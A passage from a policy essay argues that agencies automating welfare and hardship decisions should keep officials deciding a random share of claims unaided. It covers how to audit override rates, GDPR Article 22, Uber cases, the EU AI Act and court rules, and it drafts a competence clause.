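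| Protect people who disagree | Little direct evidence | Reports of fear in Poland, no trial known | Managers punish people informally |

The official gets the most practice when she records her own judgement first, because she has to find the deposits and decide what they mean before any software points to them. Green cites experiments in which this step improved decisions, though he is sceptical that such measures can fully solve the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends this step. The agency should lock the official's first answer and store it beside her final one. If she changes her mind after seeing the software's answer, she should write down which fact or argument changed it.

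An agency could also withhold the recommendation on a random share of files and use those decisions as the random sample of human decisions described earlier. This seems workable, since call workers in Allegheny had to decide 7.5 percent of reports without a score because the software lacked enough information to produce one.

In Poland and Allegheny, officials had to do extra work only when they disagreed with the machine. Requiring a written reason for every agreement would correct this but take time officials need for reading files. The agency could instead ask for written reasons for a random tenth of agreements, chosen after the official has decided, so that she would have to be ready to explain any of them.

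The time a reviewer needs depends on what she has to judge. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows an offence. If a hardship file takes 25 minutes to read and think about, an official with six working hours can review 14 a day. If her agency assigns her 60, she has six minutes for each, even if its policy allows more. A caseload limit is harder to evade than a minimum time on screen, because a reviewer under pressure can open a file and answer email until the time is up.

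*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm people's careers where managers measure how many cases they finish. It also recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong. An agency could leave overrides out of individual performance scores and take responsibility itself when a carefully reasoned override turns out badly. The European experiment suggests these measures wouldn't be enough, since people favoured their employer's interests even without any threat. Managers who want officials to challenge wrong refusals also have to count those refusals as failures, as they already do with overpayments.

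### What an auditor can check

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats the quality of oversight as something to measure from reviewers' behaviour. An auditor can compare how long a file was open with how long it takes to read, and check whether officials opened the bank statements. She can search the written reasons for identical sentences, which may mean people are copying them. Officials who always abandon their first judgement when the software differs are probably deferring to it. If planted errors of the kind described in the previous section get through, the review isn't working, even if the paperwork looks good.

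An override rate near zero is a warning sign, but the auditor has to compare it with the system's error rate. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions to pay or refuse and gets 800 wrong. If officials override 1 percent of the decisions, they correct at most 100 mistakes and leave at least 700. If the software had made only 50 mistakes, officials could have corrected all 50 with an override rate of half a percent. The auditor should also check whether officials change the data they enter to get a different decision, because Polish clerks sometimes overrode the system that way.

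A high override rate proves even less. If officials in the same example override 800 decisions, they might have found every mistake. But if they choose the 800 at random, they will correct about 64 mistakes and turn 736 right decisions into wrong ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 800 to 1,472. The bail judges whose overrides of risk scores were no better than chance came close to this random case.

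According to Green, some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the system as a sign that a decision is really automated. This gives agencies a reason to set a target for overrides, which officials could meet by overriding the system in whichever cases are easiest to justify. It is better to measure whether overrides are more common when the system is wrong. In Allegheny, call workers declined to investigate 43 percent of the reports flagged by mistake, compared with 34 percent of all flagged reports. The nine-point difference is modest, but it is evidence of judgement, which neither percentage would be alone.

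This comparison works only where someone knows which recommendations were wrong. For recommendations on contested files, such as those about leftover funeral money, the auditor has to read the reasons officials gave for agreeing or disagreeing with them.

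## Writing the arrangement into law

An agency that adopts these safeguards voluntarily can drop them at the next budget cut. Legislation would make that harder, but hardly any existing laws on automated decisions require an institution to keep practising its own judgement. Some of these laws give a person the right to a human decision or review, others require institutions to assign competent people to oversee software, and a few reserve certain decisions for people. Regulators do, however, already set minimum practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators.

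### A right to human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes three exceptions, which apply when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards, but a parliament that provided them could automate an entire benefits office without breaching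 Article 22.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that it still applies when a human gives the decision only a token review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord receiving it "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't easily avoid the article by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies.

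Four Uber drivers tested the same point in the Netherlands after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud and they lost their accounts. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, the court found for three of them that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. These requirements are sensible, but a reviewer with the whole file and full authority can still be bad at judging it, and the court had no reason to ask how recently the reviewers had decided a case without software.

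In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824.99 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and had suspended or permanently removed others for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine may be reduced or annulled, since an analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts have annulled or are still considering close to 40 percent of the total value of GDPR fines.

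Uber could comply by having someone examine each case before a driver loses access to the app. That would protect drivers much better than the old arrangement. It would also give the reviewers some practice, though only on drivers the software had already flagged.

Where the law lets software decide first and gives people a right to human intervention afterwards, how much practice human decision-makers get depends on how many people use that right. PPC Land reports on a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents did not know they had such a right. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, and similar rules in Kenya also focus on the person affected.

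### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which institutions may automate decisions, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would also change the contract exception. At present, a company must show that it needed to automate a decision, and it counts against the company if a person could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the proposal, the company could use the exception even if a person could make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, leaving human intervention as a formality.

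The Council, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. But the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the change to the contract exception in its explanatory preamble. On 21 October, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two agree on a text, the present Article 22 stays in force.

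The present test is not ideal for preserving competence either. An insurer that employs good claims assessors will struggle to show that automation is necessary, because it has an effective human alternative, while an insurer that dismissed its assessors five years ago can argue that it no longer has one. A court might refuse to let the second insurer benefit from a shortage it created, but Article 22 did nothing to prevent the dismissals.

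### A duty to provide competent oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the skill of an institution's staff. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

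Neither article applies to these systems yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that assesses benefit claims, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

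Even when Article 26 applies, it only requires competence to oversee a system. An agency could plausibly satisfy it with a training course on the software and a manual. The article doesn't require an overseer to have ever decided a claim unaided, let alone in the past year. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, but neither article requires the agency to keep people who could do the work afterwards. Without such people, an official would be reluctant to stop the system.

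Regulators could read "necessary competence" more strictly. The Commission might advise in its guidance that anyone who oversees hardship decisions should have decided some recently. This would be the easiest way to introduce a practice floor in Europe because it needs no new statute, though an agency could challenge the reading in court. Recent negotiations give little sign that governments want it. The AI Act has a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning that staff should understand the AI they use. A compromise text on the amending law, covered in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, did not require institutions to guarantee any specific level of literacy for each individual. Understanding AI is a different skill from judging claims, but a practice floor would have to set this kind of individual standard.

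EU law already goes further for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, has its own rules on human oversight and review (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026, *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*). Platforms must employ enough competent people to oversee their systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This gives dissenting reviewers the legal protection that Polish job-centre clerks lacked. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

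### Decisions reserved for people

Rijo traces Article 22 to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for any decision that assessed human behaviour. Lawmakers still accept such rules most readily for courts.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations on AI in courts for public consultation. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) quotes their principle that AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". Under the draft, courts may use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and checking documents. The draft also sets bans that no authority could relax. Courts may not use AI to decide cases or pass sentence, to profile defendants, or to score anyone's risk of reoffending, suitability for bail or credibility as a witness.

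China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in an opinion of December 2022, a policy document that guides the lower courts. Under the opinion, AI may not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. Its output may serve only as a reference, judges remain responsible for their decisions, and users may decline its help. The opinion also encourages courts to adopt AI widely, including software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge who receives such a warning keeps her formal authority, but if her superiors see it too, she may find it easier to follow the earlier judgments than to explain why they were wrong. The court would then lose one of the ways its standards change.

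Reserving decisions preserves more practice than a right of review does, because a person has to decide every case whether or not anyone complains. But both texts mainly protect judges' authority, and a judge can exercise it without using much of her skill. If software does the research and she reads its findings before forming her own view, she may notice less and less for herself.

Reserving decisions for judges also prolongs delays. India has more than 56 million pending cases, and some people wait decades for a hearing. Faster scheduling and translation will help, but judges still have to decide each case. The ban on bail scores also does harm if Indian judges predict as unevenly as the American judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied. A legislature that wanted only to preserve skill could reserve a share of cases for judges and use good software in the rest. The Indian draft makes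 more sense as a rule about who may exercise judicial power, and people can accept it on that ground whatever they think about deskilling.

### Measures that make automation easier

New Zealand and Britain have moved to make it easier to leave decisions to software. New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, which had its first reading on 29 May 2026, would let the welfare ministry approve automated systems for a wide range of benefit decisions. The government cited efficiency and consistency. Both are good reasons, because people in urgent need benefit from a quick answer and human officials often treat similar claims differently.

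The Green Party warned that claimants would lose support they are legally entitled to, and cited Robodebt. It wanted the government to hire more frontline staff instead. That would help preserve skill if the new staff decided claims themselves, rather than just explaining the software's decisions to unsuccessful claimants.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Institutions may now generally automate significant decisions without showing that automation is necessary, or that a statute or the person's consent permits it. They must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result, so they still need somebody to handle challenges. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

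American campaigners also concentrate on the person affected. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) calls for transparency, due process and assessments of bias and other harms, and for government systems that outsiders can explain and audit. An agency could meet all these demands for twenty years and still have no one left who is able to decide a claim.

### Huq's objection to a right to a human decision

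In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that nobody had given a good general justification for a right against the state to have a human decide. He considered whether people decide more accurately than machines across the whole population, whether the person judged has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, whether a machine's decision is too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual, and whether people other than the one judged are harmed. He concluded that none of these supports a general right. Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", and deal with due process, privacy and discrimination mainly by setting standards for the machine.

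Much of this is persuasive. The bail studies give little reason to assume that human decisions are more accurate, and many human officials have refused claims without listening or giving reasons. Susienka would object that a grave decision requires someone who appreciates what is at stake, but she too lets people waive a human decision.

The public interest in moral competence has a different basis, closer to the last of Huq's four justifications, because the people who benefit are mostly other claimants, many of them in the future. An individual right protects them poorly, because it belongs to the person judged, who will sensibly waive it if the software is faster and makes fewer mistakes. If everyone waives it, officials get no practice. To preserve competence, a legislature has to require human decisions even when no claimant asks for one, though only in a small share of cases. Huq's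 view of the individual right could therefore be entirely correct, and a legislature could still have good reason to keep some officials deciding claims.

This reply makes the duty harder to defend to the claimants. Those selected at random did not ask for a human decision, unlike those who exercise a right to one. The legislature would have to defend the duty as it defends jury service, by showing that the public needs it and that the burden falls fairly.

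Huq's alternative also needs people with moral competence. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, about 30 percent of the people it rates at a 30 percent risk of missing court do miss it. A court can check this for bail by counting who turned up. To check it for hardship claims, someone first has to decide what the right answers are. Past rulings are not a safe standard, as the Dutch childcare cases showed.

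### What a competence clause would contain

A competence clause would place a duty on the agency without giving each claimant a right to a human decision. New Zealand's bill offers a convenient place for one, since it has the ministry approve an automated system before using it, and Parliament could make approval depend on the clause. In plain words, a clause for hardship claims might read:

1. The agency's officials must decide at least 5 percent of hardship claims from beginning to end, without seeing the software's answer first. The agency must choose these claims at random and include extra claims of rare kinds.
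2. The agency must tell claimants about the draw. If the software disagrees with the official, a second official must review the claim before the decision takes effect. Every claimant has the same right of appeal.
3. No one may decide or review hardship claims alone without having decided at least 25 of them unaided in the previous quarter. No one may decide more than 14 in a day.
4. An independent auditor must test the officials every year on whole files, with the software switched off. On files without an agreed answer, the auditor must assess the reasons and not the outcome.
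5. The auditor must publish the test results, the error rates of the officials and the software, and any changes the agency made to the software because of what officials found.
6. Parliament must fund this work separately, and the agency may not spend the money on anything else.
7. If the officials fail the test two years in a row, the agency may not automate any further kinds of decision until they pass.
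8. The clause expires after six years unless Parliament renews it.

The numbers are placeholders, because nobody has measured how much practice this work requires. They fit an agency with 100,000 claims a year, where 5 percent gives 50 officials 25 claims each per quarter. If an official can decide 800 claims a year, deciding those 5,000 claims costs a little over six full-time salaries, not counting second reviews and tests. At an agency with 10,000 claims a year, 5 percent would give only five officials enough practice. A legislature should therefore first decide how many competent people the agency needs, then work out the share of claims from that.

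Drivers and borrowers enforce Article 22 by complaining about what happened to them, but when an agency's officials slowly lose their skill, no particular person has a complaint to bring. The auditor therefore needs binding powers, unlike the Dutch ombudsman, who could only make recommendations. The penalty for failing the test should be a freeze on further automation, which gives managers a reason to care about the results. Shutting down the software would be the wrong penalty, because officials who have just failed the test couldn't do the work without it.

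The clause should also explicitly authorise the random draw. Otherwise, if an official rejects a claim that the software would have paid, the claimant may argue in court that the agency had no legal authority to treat similar cases differently.

The clause has an expiry date because the evidence for moral deskilling is thin and the software may improve. In six years, the officials might make five times as many mistakes as the software, and Parliament might reasonably decide that keeping them in practice no longer justified the harm to claimants. But letting the clause lapse by mistake would be harder to undo than renewing it by mistake. An unnecessary renewal would waste some money and cause some avoidable errors, but Parliament could repeal the clause the next year. If the clause lapses and the officials leave, the agency may need years to rebuild their expertise. The agency should therefore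 keep its officials in practice for another year after the clause expires, so that a new government has time to reconsider.

### Who would resist it

Finance ministries would object first. Six salaries are a small sum for a large agency, but governments make hundreds of kinds of decision, and each would need its own officials, tests and auditor. The clause would also go against the EU's current policy of simplification. The Commission estimates that the Digital Omnibus could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and a new duty to employ people would be hard to present as part of that effort.

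Managers would probably dislike the published results more than the cost. Journalists will ask why the agency gives officials any claims to decide if they make more mistakes than the software, or why it lets the software decide the other 95 percent if the software makes more.

Companies that sell the software would lose very little business from a 5 percent sample. The bigger threat to them is an agency whose officials can run hardship payments by hand for a few months, because it can refuse a price rise or change suppliers. That bargaining power is a reason for finance ministries to reconsider their own objection.

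Public-sector unions would welcome the protected work but might oppose a test that could cost a member her right to decide claims. The draft allows governments to test the whole office and send individuals for retraining, which would meet part of that concern. Judges would have a stronger objection if a government tried to apply the clause to courts, because a minister who can test judges' moral reasoning can also put pressure on them. The judiciary would therefore have to run any such tests itself.

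Groups that represent claimants might be divided. Many want more human contact in welfare offices, and some helped to expose Robodebt. But they would have to tell their members that some people will wrongly lose money so that officials can stay in practice. Paying a benefit claim whenever either the official or the software approves it would largely remove this objection, but it would cost the treasury more and so strengthen the finance ministry's opposition.
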